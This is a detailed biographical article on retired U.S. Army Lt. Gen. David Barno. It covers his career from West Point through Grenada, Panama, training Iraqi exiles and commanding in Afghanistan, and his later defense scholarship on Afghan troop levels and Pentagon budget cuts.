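# David Barno: Army Career, Command in Afghanistan and Work as a Defense Scholar

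## From West Point to general officer, 1972 to 2003

David W. Barno is a retired U.S. Army lieutenant general who commanded American and coalition forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. He left the Army in 2006 and has since worked as a defense analyst, columnist and university teacher, often with the political scientist Nora Bensahel. According to *LTG (Ret) David W. Barno, USA*, an official biography from the Reserve Forces Policy Board, he served on active duty for thirty years as an infantry officer, Ranger and paratrooper, and commanded "at every level".

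A lieutenant leads a platoon of about forty soldiers. A captain commands a company of three or four platoons, and a lieutenant colonel commands a battalion of several companies, with perhaps 500 to 800 soldiers. A colonel commands a brigade of several battalions, and a major general commands a division of 10,000 or more soldiers. Above colonel, a brigadier general wears one star, a major general two, and a lieutenant general, Barno's final rank, three.

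### West Point and the Army after Vietnam

Barno grew up in Endicott, New York, in a house full of military memorabilia. In eighth grade he decided to attend West Point and become an Army officer, he recalls in an interview for Witness to War, which collects combat veterans' oral histories. He entered in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Many of his instructors had served there, and every cadet had the war in mind, according to Witness to War's *LTG David Barno*. After Saigon fell in April 1975, a year before his class graduated, the cadets knew they would not be going to Vietnam.

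The defeat in Vietnam led the Army to drop the study of counterinsurgency, a campaign against an armed rebellion that aims to win over and protect the population as well as fight the rebels. Counterterrorism is narrower and consists of finding members of terrorist groups and killing or capturing them. The Association of American Rhodes Scholars' *A Soldier Reports*, a review of a memoir by the former Army officer John Nagl, says counterinsurgency was "forgotten after Vietnam", above all by the conventional forces. Nagl helped write the manual that later brought it back into American doctrine, the military's official written guidance on how to fight. In The SAIS Observer's *Soldier Scholar On Modern War* (2014), he argued that insurgencies are not going away, so the United States should learn to fight them.

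Nagl and his reviewer both wanted to revive counterinsurgency, which the Army had largely, but not entirely, forgotten. Barno took a course on revolutionary warfare at West Point and later went back to his class notes in Kabul.

Barno was commissioned as an infantry officer from West Point in 1976 and joined the 25th Infantry Division, where he led rifle, weapons and scout platoons and then commanded a company. The interview summary describes the Army of those years as "broken", and he relished the work of rebuilding it. During his four years in the division, he also grew to respect the new Ranger battalions and decided that he should serve there next.

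### Grenada and Panama

By October 1983 Barno was twenty-nine and commanding a company in the 1st Ranger Battalion. Rangers are the Army's elite light infantry, trained to carry out raids and to seize airfields, often by parachute, so that other forces can land. On a Friday that month he heard about Grenada, a small Caribbean island in the middle of a bloody Marxist coup. The following Monday he was flying there with an invasion force whose stated purpose was to rescue American medical students.

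Nearly four decades later, Barno told the story of Grenada to a class he was teaching with Bensahel, and *Grenada, the Evacuation of Afghanistan, and the Future of War* (Barno and Bensahel, 2021) recounts it. On the first day, enemy fire brought down three American helicopters and left many others unfit to fly. Landings planned for darkness took place in daylight. Army, Marine and special operations units could not talk to one another or to the aircraft overhead because their radios were incompatible or nobody had shared the frequencies and call signs. The services lacked basic intelligence, and each used a different tourist map. By nightfall, the force had more than a dozen dead and over three dozen wounded, and the enemy still held many of the important objectives. Barno remembers thinking, "This is what losing feels like."

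Barno first saw combat on the third day of the Grenada operation, which was supposed to last one day, according to Witness to War. Some of the first-day account he gave with Bensahel must therefore rest on what he watched or learned afterward, and they told it to make an argument about future wars. Still, the failures were bad enough to bring on congressional hearings. Barno and Bensahel count them among the key reasons for the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which strengthened the commanders who direct all the services together in the field. Barno says he took from Grenada a warning that a trained force can find itself fighting with no time, no maps and no working radios, but he also credits the hearings with helping to fix the problems.

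He then attended the Army Command and General Staff College, its school for mid-career officers, and in 1988 joined the 2nd Ranger Battalion as operations officer, responsible for planning its missions. The United States was already preparing to invade Panama, then ruled by the dictator Manuel Noriega. In December 1989, Barno boarded a C-130 transport in freezing cold at Fort Benning, Georgia, and parachuted at night from about 500 feet over the airfield and barracks at Rio Hato. Ground fire hit most of the jumpers' aircraft.

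The Panama operation was dangerous, but unlike in Grenada, the Rangers had rehearsed and there was what the interview summary calls "a real plan". The comparison is somewhat unfair to Grenada, because planners had only a weekend to prepare for it and months to prepare for Panama, where the United States already had bases and thousands of troops. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reforms and how much from the extra time.

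### Two battalions, a brigade and the first stars

He rose steadily in the posts that followed. National Defense University's *Lieutenant General David W. Barno, U.S. Army (retired), Director*, the fullest official biography, lists command of a parachute infantry battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division and then of the 2nd Ranger Battalion, his third tour with the Rangers. Over his career he made more than 110 parachute jumps. He saw no combat in these years. The 1991 war over Kuwait was fought mainly with tanks and armored vehicles, and he watched it from afar. For the rest of the decade the Army was busy with peacekeeping and unsure whether that was its new purpose.

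He attended the Army War College, which prepares officers for senior command, and earned a master's degree in national security studies from Georgetown University. His brigade, at Fort Polk in Louisiana, supported the Joint Readiness Training Center, where visiting units fight mock battles. He then moved to Norfolk, Virginia, to direct a program that trained joint task forces, which combine several services under a single commander. His service in Grenada, where troops had used tourist maps, made him a reasonable choice for that job.

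The Army selected Barno for brigadier general, and in June 1999 he became assistant commander for operations of the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, his first division. A year later he moved to US Pacific Command as deputy director of operations.

Published accounts date Barno's promotion to major general to either 2001 or 1 February 2003. National Defense University places only his *selection* for the rank in 2001. The Congressional Record's *Nominations Returned* (2001) supports this, listing him among the brigadier generals nominated for promotion, along with David Petraeus, Raymond Odierno and Karl Eikenberry. The Senate returned the whole list to the president on 3 August 2001 under one of its standing rules, together with many Air Force, Navy and Marine nominations, so the return was not a judgment on Barno. Reuters was already calling him a major general on 16 January 2003. He was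 most likely wearing two stars before the promotion formally took effect in February, a common Army practice known as frocking.

By then he was commanding Fort Jackson in South Carolina, the Army's largest training base. His only war experience was in two short invasions, both against conventional or lightly organized opponents, and none of his listed posts had involved anything like a counterinsurgency.

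### Task Force Warrior

In January 2003 Barno took Task Force Warrior, a group of Army trainers, to Taszar, an air base in southern Hungary. There they prepared Iraqi exiles, known as the Free Iraqi Forces, for the invasion of Iraq. The legal basis was the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, which allowed the U.S. government to train and equip opponents of Saddam Hussein.

*DoD's Use of Iraqi Exiles* (Mason, 2006), a Navy lieutenant's thesis and the most detailed history of the program, traces it to June 2002, when the Army told its training command to prepare for as many as 5,000 exiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff at first imagined an infantry battalion, a military police company and a company for civil-military operations, meaning work with local officials, relief agencies and displaced people. They settled for the civil-military work and a little policing because so few recruits were available.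 Opposition groups submitted about 5,000 names, and the Pentagon chose 78. The State Department, the FBI and the CIA helped with the screening, and each student then took a three-hour polygraph test in Hungary. Pay was another obstacle, since the exiles received a little over $1,000 a month and no insurance, while contractors offered interpreters much more.

Barno described the course to reporters in the Department of Defense's *Briefing on Free Iraqi Forces* (2003), speaking by telephone from Taszar on 14 March, six days before the invasion. In the four-week course, students first learned self-defense with a 9mm pistol, the use of protective suits against chemical attack, map-reading and the law of armed conflict. They then studied the daily work of a civil-military operations center and how to deal with bodies such as the Red Cross. The average age in the first class was about 38, while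 most of the trainers were used to American teenagers. The trainers held critiques almost every day and adjusted their methods. They learned, for example, that the Iraqis were uneasy with individual praise and responded better to recognition of the whole group. An instructor told Mason that the training had rougher moments. Hired translators had put the slides into the wrong kind of Arabic, and in a lesson on range safety "fields of fire" was translated as "burn the fields".

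The reporters mostly wanted to know how many exiles there were. Barno declined to say for security reasons, but he said that Hungary had agreed to as many as 3,000 that year, that there were "significant numbers in the pipeline" and that he expected a third class soon.

Task Force Warrior trained only two classes. The first had 53 students and the second 23, by Mason's count, although Magyar News' *Hungarian Iraqi training halted* (2003) put the second at 26. Mason uses a total of 69 to calculate the cost, the same number that Gilmore's *Free Iraqi forces*, written for the military's press service, reported for the contingent in Iraq. By any of these counts, the task force trained fewer than 80 people out of a planned 3,000. The program cost more than $63 million, or roughly $800,000 to $900,000 per graduate.

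The graduates were still useful. The first class flew to Kuwait on 5 March, and the military divided it among Marine, Army and civil affairs units that expected to operate near the exiles' hometowns. In the port of Umm Qasr, they helped town officials restore the water supply and re-establish the police and fire departments. Brigadier General John Kern, who commanded many of them, told Gilmore and other Pentagon reporters that their presence brought "an automatic trust" with local people. Kern had good reason to sound positive at a wartime press conference, but Mason, who judged the program's results mixed, also thought the exiles had done well wherever they were present.

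Barno had told reporters in March that the exiles had no training in negotiating surrenders, but on 7 April four Kurdish graduates and three American officers arrived in northern Iraq to seek them. They brought a Pentagon message for the commanders of thirteen Republican Guard units around Mosul, promising that anyone who had not committed war crimes could surrender without reprisal. Ghalib Bradosti, one of the four graduates and a tribal leader's son, found vehicles, food and guards through his family, and tribal networks carried the message. Hundreds of Iraqi soldiers laid down their arms. Mason heard this account from Bradosti and checked it against the task force's own briefing, so both sources came from within the program.

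By then the training had already stopped. A spokesman told AFP's *US suspends Iraqi exiles training in Hungary* (2003) that the military had shifted its focus to operations in Iraq, and he would not discuss suggestions that volunteers had run out. Commanders in the field were asking for more exiles, Mason found, but many senior leaders believed that the war was nearly over and saw no use for another class. Barno proposed to keep the school open with contract instructors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense refused, and the program closed in late April. Its graduates had served in Iraq for less than two months, though Bradosti stayed on with an American civil affairs battalion. (The similarly named Free Iraqi Fighting Forces, several hundred men loyal to the politician Ahmad Chalabi, were a separate and untrained body that broke up after accusations of looting.)

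The task force was small, but it helped Barno's career. His superiors noticed how he handled it, according to Witness to War, and his next major assignment was Afghanistan.

### The Warrior Ethos

In the months between Barno's assignments in Hungary and Kabul, the Army was writing a new statement of what it expected of its soldiers, the Warrior Ethos. It consists of four sentences within the longer Soldier's Creed. The first is "I will always place the mission first", the next two rule out accepting defeat and quitting, and the last is "I will never leave a fallen comrade." A University of Akron lesson for officer cadets illustrates it with Gary Gordon and Randall Shughart, two snipers who died in Mogadishu in 1993 defending the crew of a crashed helicopter.

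The Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, wanted the ethos because he was trying to make the force lighter and quicker to deploy, an effort known as Transformation. Mechanics and clerks were to think of themselves as fighters too. In a statement reproduced by Army MWR, the service's welfare and recreation arm, Shinseki argued that the Army had always held to such an ethos but now needed "a renewed effort" to make sure that *all* soldiers understood it.

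It is unclear how much of the ethos Barno wrote. Some accounts call him the principal author and the head of the chief of staff's task force on the subject. Army MWR credits members of a team within Task Force Soldier, which belonged to Fort Benning rather than Barno's post, and names no individual. The National Defense University's otherwise thorough biography does not mention the ethos. The timing would have allowed him to play a leading part, since the program began in May 2003, just after Task Force Warrior closed, and he did not leave for Afghanistan until October.

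Some critics inside the Army think the text presents a Cold War picture of soldiering as all combat, which fits badly with the long campaigns after 2001. They have a point, because none of the four sentences mentions the civilians a counterinsurgency aims to protect. General Peter Schoomaker, Shinseki's successor, approved the new creed on 13 November 2003. Barno was in Kabul by then, and later that month he became the first member of his West Point class to reach three stars.

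## Command in Afghanistan, 2003 to 2005

When Barno took command, the war in Afghanistan had become a lower priority than the one in Iraq. In mid-2003 the American-led coalition had just over 12,000 troops in Afghanistan, and a single ground combat brigade was responsible for a country the size of Texas. That spring the Army had brought home a corps headquarters of about 400 people under a three-star general, leaving the staff of one division, at the old Soviet air base of Bagram north of Kabul, to run both the daily fighting and the wider campaign. Barno thought this change was meant to save people for Iraq, according to *A Different Kind of War* (Wright, Bird and colleagues, 2010), the Army's first full history of these years. Neumann, Mundey and Mikolashek, in *Operation Enduring Freedom*, a shorter Army history, put Iraq's share of the American forces deployed in the region at almost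 90 percent from 2003 to 2005.

### A new headquarters in Kabul

General John Abizaid led Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia. He decided that one division staff could not do both jobs, and he wanted a senior officer in the capital to deal with the Afghan government, the American embassy and the allies. This led to the creation of Combined Forces Command-Afghanistan (CFC-A), a three-star headquarters that answered to Central Command and directed the whole campaign. The division headquarters at Bagram now answered to CFC-A and concentrated on the fighting. Abizaid described Barno's job as "big POL and little MIL", meaning mostly political and only a little military, but Barno soon found that the military part was also large.

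NATO's International Security Assistance Force, about 5,500 troops who at first worked only in Kabul, had a separate chain of command. In October 2004 it took responsibility for nine northern provinces, but no single commander directed both forces.

Accounts of when Barno arrived range from July to November 2003. July is too early, because Abizaid took over Central Command only that month and asked Barno to set up the headquarters in late summer. In the notes to "Fighting 'The Other War'", his 2007 article on the campaign (reprinted in a collection on counterinsurgency by Military Review, 2008), Barno writes that he first visited in September, was working with a small staff in October and formally assumed command in November. An essay in Small Wars Journal dates the command to October, and Neumann and colleagues date his arrival to November, so they are probably describing different steps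 of the same move.

Barno began with six people, half of whom had served in his battalion in the 82nd Airborne Division a decade earlier. Central Command had expected a staff of about a dozen to borrow help from Bagram. That arrangement failed, and he spent much of the next eighteen months looking for officers. The Pentagon sent him individual reservists, some of whom had not been on active duty for years, and he could not get graduates of the Army's advanced planning school even after asking the chief of staff in person. By May 2005 he had just over 400 people by his own count, though Wright and colleagues put the staff at roughly 270 in the middle of that year.

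### A strategy without a manual

The strategy began with a request from Lakhdar Brahimi, the Algerian diplomat who led the UN mission. He had to organize elections in 2004 but could not safely send his people into much of the Pashtun south, so he asked Barno for a plan. A British colonel and his planning section, who then made up more than two-thirds of the headquarters, wrote one in ten days and called it "Security Strategy South and East". It grew into a counterinsurgency plan for the entire country, written jointly with the embassy, and eventually ran to 400 pages.

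Barno had no current doctrine to follow, and he admitted that neither he nor his American officers had much training in counterinsurgency. Besides his old West Point course books, he read Nagl's *Learning to Eat Soup with a Knife* and Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which is about the later years in Vietnam. Several of his British officers had served in Northern Ireland. At a base near the Pakistani border, Barno asked a battalion commander how he had retrained his leaders in the middle of a combat tour, and the officer answered "Books-A-Million.Com". Colonel David Lamm, one of Barno's chiefs of staff, thought the lack of an official manual was lucky because it left people free to use their initiative.

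Barno's main decision was to treat the Afghan people as the "center of gravity", a military term for what a campaign's success depends on. His predecessors had focused on the enemy. Their units left large bases on raids lasting from a few days to several weeks, acted on a tip and returned. Sometimes they searched a whole village because of bad information. Barno thought this approach was dangerous in a country that had violently expelled two British armies and a Soviet one. He described Afghan tolerance of foreign troops as a "bag of capital" that civilian deaths, abuse of prisoners and insults to elders would use up faster.

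The plan had five parts beneath this principle, and Barno drew them as pillars holding up a roof. Under "defeat terrorism and deny sanctuary", special operations units kept hunting al-Qaeda's leaders, while ordinary infantry combined fighting with mediation between clans and relief work. "Enable the Afghan security structure" meant building the national army and, later, the police. "Sustain area ownership" gave each brigade and battalion its own territory. "Enable reconstruction and good governance" was meant to extend the Kabul government's authority into the provinces. Barno handled most of the last pillar, "engage regional states", himself. It largely meant dealing with Pakistan, where the Taliban had its refuge. All five pillars included an effort to win over public opinion.

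Area ownership was the biggest change for soldiers. Units now stayed in one district or province for up to a year, and their commanders had money for local projects and answered for the results. Barno compared the commanders to New York police captains in the 1990s, whose superiors held them responsible for crime in their precincts. Some evidence suggests that the approach worked. One battalion commander told the headquarters that villagers were at first afraid of his men, then curious, then willing to talk. Neumann and colleagues found that weapons caches reported by Afghans almost doubled between February 2004 and February 2005, and that local people turned in 90 percent of the roadside bombs that the coalition discovered. They attribute these results partly to the growing presence of Afghan soldiers.

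The change was slower than it looks in the diagram, and large sweeps continued through the winter. In Operation Mountain Avalanche in December 2003, more than 2,000 troops searched six provinces, killed ten enemy fighters and detained over a hundred people. When the 25th Infantry Division took over at Bagram the next spring, its officers still expected to spend their tour killing and capturing Taliban. Brigadier General Bernard Champoux, one of its deputy commanders, said it took them about sixty days to understand that voter registration and the election mattered more.

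Provincial reconstruction teams were small units of soldiers and civilians that supported local government and rebuilding. When Barno arrived, there were four, mostly in quiet places. He broke up a civil affairs headquarters and used its staff to create new teams in the south and east before the snow melted in 2004. An American team had 80 to 100 people and could barely defend itself, but aircraft could reach it within about twenty minutes. The teams lacked civilian expertise. A typical team of 80 included only three civilians, Wright and colleagues report, and Barno was disappointed that other government departments would not fill the positions assigned to them. Some teams put up buildings or supplied equipment that local people lacked the skills and money to maintain.

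Pakistan was harder to influence than Barno's article implies. He credits close military ties with helping to bring about the Pakistani army's 2004 offensive in the tribal areas, which he says noticeably disrupted the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Neumann and colleagues give a less favorable account, in which Pakistani losses were heavy, President Pervez Musharraf sought truces with the tribes, and the Taliban and al-Qaeda leaders survived.

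### Khalilzad and Rumsfeld

An American ambassador and general in the same country report to different departments, and their chains of command meet only at the president. In Afghanistan, the ambassador and the commander had also worked more than forty kilometers apart. Zalmay Khalilzad arrived as full-time ambassador on Thanksgiving Day 2003, and Barno took an office beside his and moved into half a trailer on the embassy compound. They met six mornings a week with the heads of the aid, intelligence and army-training missions. Barno also lent Khalilzad five military planners, known as the "piglets" after their group's initials, because the embassy was new and short of staff. Lieutenant Colonel Tucker Mansager, who handled political-military affairs at CFC-A, thought that nearly every other lesson of the command followed from putting the two leaders in the same place.

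The arrangement depended heavily on two people getting on well, and nothing in the system required their successors to repeat it. Khalilzad also remained a presidential envoy and could speak directly to George W. Bush, an advantage that a general could not have arranged for himself.

This access was useful because the strategy did not fit easily with the views of Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, who was above Abizaid in Barno's chain of command. Rumsfeld believed in 2003 that Afghanistan had entered a period of stability, and he wanted Afghan institutions, rather than large foreign forces, to preserve it. American policy explicitly excluded "nation-building", but Barno's plan had soldiers supporting elections, governors, schools and courts, which is nation-building by most definitions. Before the new command arrived, unit commanders were not allowed to describe their work as counterinsurgency,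 because their official mission was counterterrorism.

Pressure from Washington most clearly affected the Afghan army, which Rumsfeld wanted built faster so that the coalition could hand over security sooner. The trainers began producing several battalions at once, but extra instructors were slow to arrive, so the teams attached to Afghan units shrank from sixteen members to twelve. Uniforms, vehicles and habitable barracks ran short. However, Barno got many of the combat troops he requested, including an additional brigade in 2004.

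### Civilian deaths and detainees

In early December 2003, about a month after Barno took command, an American air strike aimed at a Taliban suspect in Ghazni province killed nine children. His strategy was meant to prevent such events, and tighter guidance to the troops followed.

In the Military Review article, Barno describes a "near-ironclad" ban on using aircraft against targets that were not in close combat with coalition troops. Strikes based only on technical intelligence, such as intercepted signals, almost ended. He explains that they seldom succeeded and often killed civilians, and that he accepted some loss of military effect to keep Afghan support. He does not mention the Ghazni strike.

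Complaints from President Hamid Karzai about raids and searches led to a second set of rules, the "Fifteen Points". Soldiers were to ask residents to open locked doors before forcing them, and to avoid binding people's hands unless security required it. Night searches needed a regional commander's approval. Units that detained people and then released them were to spend reconstruction money in the area. Barno believed that these rules gave the coalition perhaps years of additional freedom to operate. He based this on the favorable reactions he saw from Karzai, the cabinet and the public, so the claim is hard to test.

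The worst known detainee abuse happened before Barno took command. Two Afghan prisoners died at Bagram in December 2002 after American soldiers beat them. In May 2004, after photographs from Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had caused a worldwide scandal, Barno ordered Brigadier General Charles Jacoby to inspect the American detention sites in Afghanistan. Jacoby reported that the troops understood their duty to treat prisoners humanely, but that standards varied from base to base and the lack of clear, common rules increased the risk of abuse. The inspection was a reasonable step but hardly independent, since Jacoby was a deputy commander of the task force that ran the sites. The public saw his report only later, with parts blacked out.

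### The results he claimed

By the time Barno left in May 2005, the number of reconstruction teams had increased from 4 to 19 and the Afghan army had grown from about 6,000 soldiers to 25,000. About 8.5 million Afghans had voted in the presidential election of October 2004. Barno put the number of Americans killed at 82.

The evidence supports the figure for reconstruction teams. Neumann and colleagues count 12 by the spring of 2004 and list 14 under the American regional commands later that year. Five British, German and Dutch teams in the north bring the total to 19, but those five belonged to NATO's force, so the total describes the international effort and not only Barno's command.

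By March 2005, 18,300 Afghan soldiers had completed training, about 42 percent of the planned force. Barno's figure of 25,000 for May 2005 probably included recruits still in training. Both numbers overstate how many soldiers were available on a given day. Desertion averaged around 20 percent in the army's first two years. Afghanistan had no working banks, so men often took their pay home, and then stayed for the harvest. Barno says that no Afghan army unit broke in combat between 2003 and 2005, but the army was still small and relied on American trainers for supplies.

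The election was the strongest result. Barno had made a successful election the main military effort of 2004, and he achieved it. He gives 10.5 million registered voters, while Neumann and colleagues give 10.8 million, 42 percent of them women. Around four in five registered voters took part, and there were only a handful of attacks on election day. Barno's count of 82 American deaths over nineteen months is plausible. It comes to a little over four a month, and the Army historians give a coalition average of five for 2002 through 2004.

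The two Army histories disagree about whether the insurgency was weakening, which none of these figures measures. Neumann and colleagues say that a fall in violence during 2003 made the new approach possible. Wright and colleagues describe a slow, steady rise, citing a count by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which attacks went from 10 in the first quarter of 2002 to nearly 40 in the last quarter of 2003. Attacks killed twelve aid workers in 2003 and about twice as many in 2004. RAND's count seems the better guide because it rests on recorded incidents, and it makes Barno's description of "relative stability" look generous. The Taliban was not shrinking, although it could not stop the election.

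### The light footprint

The main dispute about Barno's command concerns the light footprint, the policy of keeping the number of foreign troops small. He inherited the policy and defended it. In a note to his 2007 article, he compared fewer than 20,000 Western troops in 2003 with more than 100,000 Soviet troops at their peak, and said that the light footprint still held "great advantages" despite its challenges. He argued that Afghans would have lost patience sooner with a larger foreign force. When the Army's historians asked him about troop levels, he said, "I was very comfortable with the troops I got."

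A draft of the Army history *A Different Kind of War* called the small footprint a major drawback and said that inadequate resources had cost the coalition chances to stabilize the country, according to a New York Times report carried by History News Network as *Army Historians Find Early Missteps in Afghanistan*. Barno had read an early draft of the book and sent back recommendations.

Their example was a battalion of 800 soldiers responsible for a province the size of Vermont. Vermont covers about 24,900 square kilometers, or roughly 31 per soldier. The comparison is loose. In the published book, the area, around Khost, is 10,000 square kilometers, well under half the size of Vermont, or 12.5 per soldier. Neumann and colleagues mention a battalion with 2,000 square miles, or about 6.5 square kilometers per soldier. Even 6.5 square kilometers is far too much for one person to guard, and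 some of a battalion's 800 soldiers will be asleep, repairing trucks or defending the base.

The Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggested about twenty soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents, or 620,000 for Afghanistan's 31 million people. Barno's foreign troops amounted to fewer than one per 1,000, a very large gap even though the rule is crude and the north was mostly calm.

Barno answered that he had never meant to secure every village. His battalions would learn their areas, drive out the enemy and win over the people, who would then help Afghan forces keep the Taliban from returning. This plan is coherent, but it relies on villagers to take great risks. Someone who welcomes a new well and likes the local American captain may still say nothing about the Taliban if its fighters can come at night and the captain is two valleys away. Neumann and colleagues conclude that Barno,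 short of troops, concentrated them in the provinces along the Pakistani border and left a sizable part of the countryside to the enemy, which later expanded from there.

Barno may well have been right that a very large foreign army would provoke resistance, but that does not show that 20,000 troops was the right number. His own conduct suggests that he wanted somewhat more. American forces rose from just under 10,000 to around 18,000 in the year to June 2004, partly because he asked for reinforcements for the election. His endorsement of the troop level was also weaker than it sounds, because he was comfortable with it given that the war in Iraq came first.

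### After Barno

In November 2005, a former CFC-A chief of staff asked in Armed Forces Journal why the United States was winning in Afghanistan, and answered that "we've gotten the strategy reasonably right" (*Success in Afghanistan means fighting several wars at once*, 2005). Suicide attacks in the country rose from 17 that year to 139 in 2006.

Barno blamed changes made after he left. His successor was Lieutenant General Karl Eikenberry, who had earlier run the program to build the Afghan army. Without naming him, Barno wrote that later military and civilian leaders "held differing views" and had significantly altered the strategy. By 2007 no senior American commander lived and worked at the embassy, units had less of a hold on fixed areas, aggressive air strikes had returned, and the military had closed CFC-A. Eikenberry did not make all of these changes. In 2005 Washington announced that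 NATO would take over operations across the country and that 2,500 American combat troops would leave. Barno thought those announcements did more than any other American action since 2001 to turn the calculations of friends and enemies against the United States. He recalled that Afghans had often asked whether the Americans would abandon them again.

Barno's account is persuasive on the damage done by divided command and an early signal of departure, but weaker on timing. Taliban leaders had been reorganizing around the Pakistani city of Quetta since before he arrived, and neither his five pillars nor his trips to Islamabad removed that refuge. The campaign's gains were probably not very secure if eighteen months of neglect could undo them.

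Barno also had doubts about parts of his own record. He regretted that the military did not gain joint oversight of police training until mid-2005, although the police are supposed to be the first line of defense against an insurgency. He complained that, with yearly rotations, "the first day of school" came every twelve months. He thought the greatest flaw in American counterinsurgency was the failure to combine military and civilian power, which he likened to hitting an opponent with five outstretched fingers instead of a fist.

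## From the Army to think tanks and universities

After leaving Kabul, Barno spent his last assignment supervising Army bases around the world, with 78,000 workers and a budget of $13 billion, according to Thayer Leader Development, a leadership-training company that lists him among its faculty. He had spent most of his career leading or training soldiers, but this job was almost entirely management. He retired from the Army in 2006.

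He then moved to the National Defense University in Washington, where he headed the Near East South Asia Center for Strategic Studies. The Pentagon runs several regional centers like this one, where American and foreign officials meet for courses and discussion. Barno held the post until 2010 and traveled widely in the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia. From 2007 to 2009 he also chaired a committee that advised the Department of Veterans Affairs on veterans of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and their families.

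### A smaller force for Afghanistan

In 2010 Barno joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank then led by John Nagl, whose book on counterinsurgency Barno had read in Kabul. CNAS calls itself nonpartisan, but Breaking Defense pointed out that it had close ties to the Obama administration.

His first major report there was about the war in Afghanistan, where he had commanded. President Obama had sent 30,000 more troops, which brought the international force to about 140,000, and had promised to start withdrawing them in July 2011. The Afghan government wanted full responsibility for security by 2014, but the Obama administration had not said what American force, if any, would stay after that. In *Responsible Transition*, Barno and Exum (2010) proposed a force of 25,000 to 35,000 American troops, plus 5,000 to 10,000 from allied countries.

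The reduction would take three years. In the first half of 2011, Afghan forces would start taking over the quieter north and west. By the end of 2012, the Americans would have withdrawn between a third and a half of their 100,000 troops, and the rest would mostly advise Afghan units. The reduction would be complete by July 2014. Barno and Exum expected the remaining force to cost $25 billion to $30 billion a year, about 75 percent less than the Pentagon was spending on the war in 2011.

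In 2003 Barno had shifted American soldiers from hunting terrorists toward protecting Afghans. He now wanted Afghan troops to take over that protection while American special operations forces concentrated on al-Qaeda. He and Exum thought only two American interests in the region were vital: stopping al-Qaeda from regaining a refuge and keeping Pakistan's nuclear weapons away from extremists. They classed human rights as important but not vital. They also wanted Washington to press Pakistan publicly, if necessary by threatening its aid, because private complaints had not ended its support for the Taliban.

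They considered three alternatives. A rapid withdrawal would destroy the informant networks that made strikes on terrorists possible. A counterterrorism force of about 10,000 would be too small to give the Afghan army enough aircraft, advisers and medical help, and might end up fighting for its own survival. They conceded that a full counterinsurgency campaign might work with enough time and money, but doubted that the American public would support one beyond 2014.

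American troop levels passed through the range Barno and Exum recommended. In *Transition in Afghanistan* (Barno, 2013), his testimony to Congress, Barno expected about 32,000 troops by February 2014. But he and Exum had meant their figure to last, and by 2015 the force had fallen to roughly the 10,000 they had called inadequate.

The plan's weak point was its reliance on the Afghan army. Barno and Exum admitted that American troops had arguably broken the insurgency in Iraq before handing over to local forces, and that this was unlikely to happen in Afghanistan. If the Afghan army failed, they argued, the Americans could retreat to bases near Mazar-e-Sharif, because the north's ethnic makeup would prevent the Taliban from holding it. The Taliban captured Mazar-e-Sharif in August 2021, a day before Kabul. Barno and Exum had been too confident about the north, though this did not test the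 whole plan, since almost all American troops had left by then.

### Bensahel and the defense budget

At CNAS, Barno began working with Bensahel, who had earned her doctorate at Stanford and worked there as a research assistant to William Perry, a former secretary of defense. She spent more than eleven years at RAND and rose to senior political scientist, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Nora Bensahel*. She also taught graduate classes at Georgetown for over a decade.

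By 2011 Bensahel was CNAS's deputy director of studies and Barno was a senior adviser. That year they worked together on Responsible Defense, a project on how the United States could spend less on its military and still protect its main interests. The project was supposed to last a year but grew into a program, which Barno directed and later co-directed with Bensahel.

Their first report, *Hard Choices* (Barno, Bensahel and Sharp, 2011), responded to the Budget Control Act of August 2011, which capped federal spending and threatened automatic cuts if a congressional committee could not agree on further savings. The report set out four ways to cut the Pentagon's yearly budget, which was $530 billion, not counting the wars. It measured the savings over ten years against a budget that rose only with inflation.

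| Option | Ten-year savings | Active-duty Army | Marine Corps | Risk, in the authors' judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposition and Reset | $382.5 billion | 482,000 | 175,000 | Modest and acceptable |
| Constrained Global Presence | $501.7 billion | 482,000 | 175,000 | Significant but acceptable |
| Selective Leverage | $664.8 billion | 460,000 | 162,500 | High |
| Focused Economy of Force | $821.7 billion | 430,000 | 150,000 | Very high |

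The Pentagon had been planning for 520,000 soldiers and 187,000 Marines. The mildest option also cut purchases of the F-35, a new stealth fighter, by a quarter. The second cut them by half and retired one of eleven aircraft carriers. The third bought fewer attack submarines and amphibious ships, and the fourth canceled the Marine Corps version of the F-35.

Most of the savings came from less visible cuts. The second option saved $119 billion more than the first, and ships and aircraft accounted for only about $32 billion of that. The rest came from deeper cuts to intelligence, research, civilian staff, headquarters and similar items. The research cuts were in tension with the authors' call for more investment in new technology. Every option added $15 billion for advanced unmanned systems, but even the mildest took more than $56 billion from research and development.

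Barno and his co-authors warned that cuts larger than $500 billion to $550 billion would put U.S. global strategy at high risk unless the country lowered its ambitions or reformed military pay and benefits, which took up about 34 percent of the Pentagon's yearly budget. They left pay and benefits out of the four options because such reforms were politically difficult and could change who joined the military and who stayed.

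Barno and his co-authors wanted to put the Navy and Air Force first. They expected the Pacific to matter most, followed by the Middle East, and they thought the country could rebuild an army faster than it could restart closed production lines for ships and aircraft. Barno, a career infantryman, was therefore proposing to shrink the Army. Travis Sharp, the third author, said at the launch that the Pentagon should stop giving the services roughly equal shares of the budget.

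Tom Donnelly of the American Enterprise Institute objected that foreign wars would break out anyway and draw in the United States, so the country should keep a force able to fight anywhere at any time. Gordon Adams, a former White House budget official, replied that wars like the one in Iraq were a choice, according to The National Interest's *"Hard Choices" Under Discussion at CNAS* (2011).

Barno and his co-authors agreed that ground wars often start unexpectedly, and they proposed moving tanks and artillery into the reserves so that the country could call them back. But mobilizing reserves takes time. Under the harshest option, they wrote, an enemy might seize territory before enough American troops arrived, and retaking it could mean a longer and bloodier war. Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Hard Choices report is a good start* (2011) praised the specific figures but called for future studies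 to test how each smaller force would respond to sample crises, which would have helped settle the argument with Donnelly.

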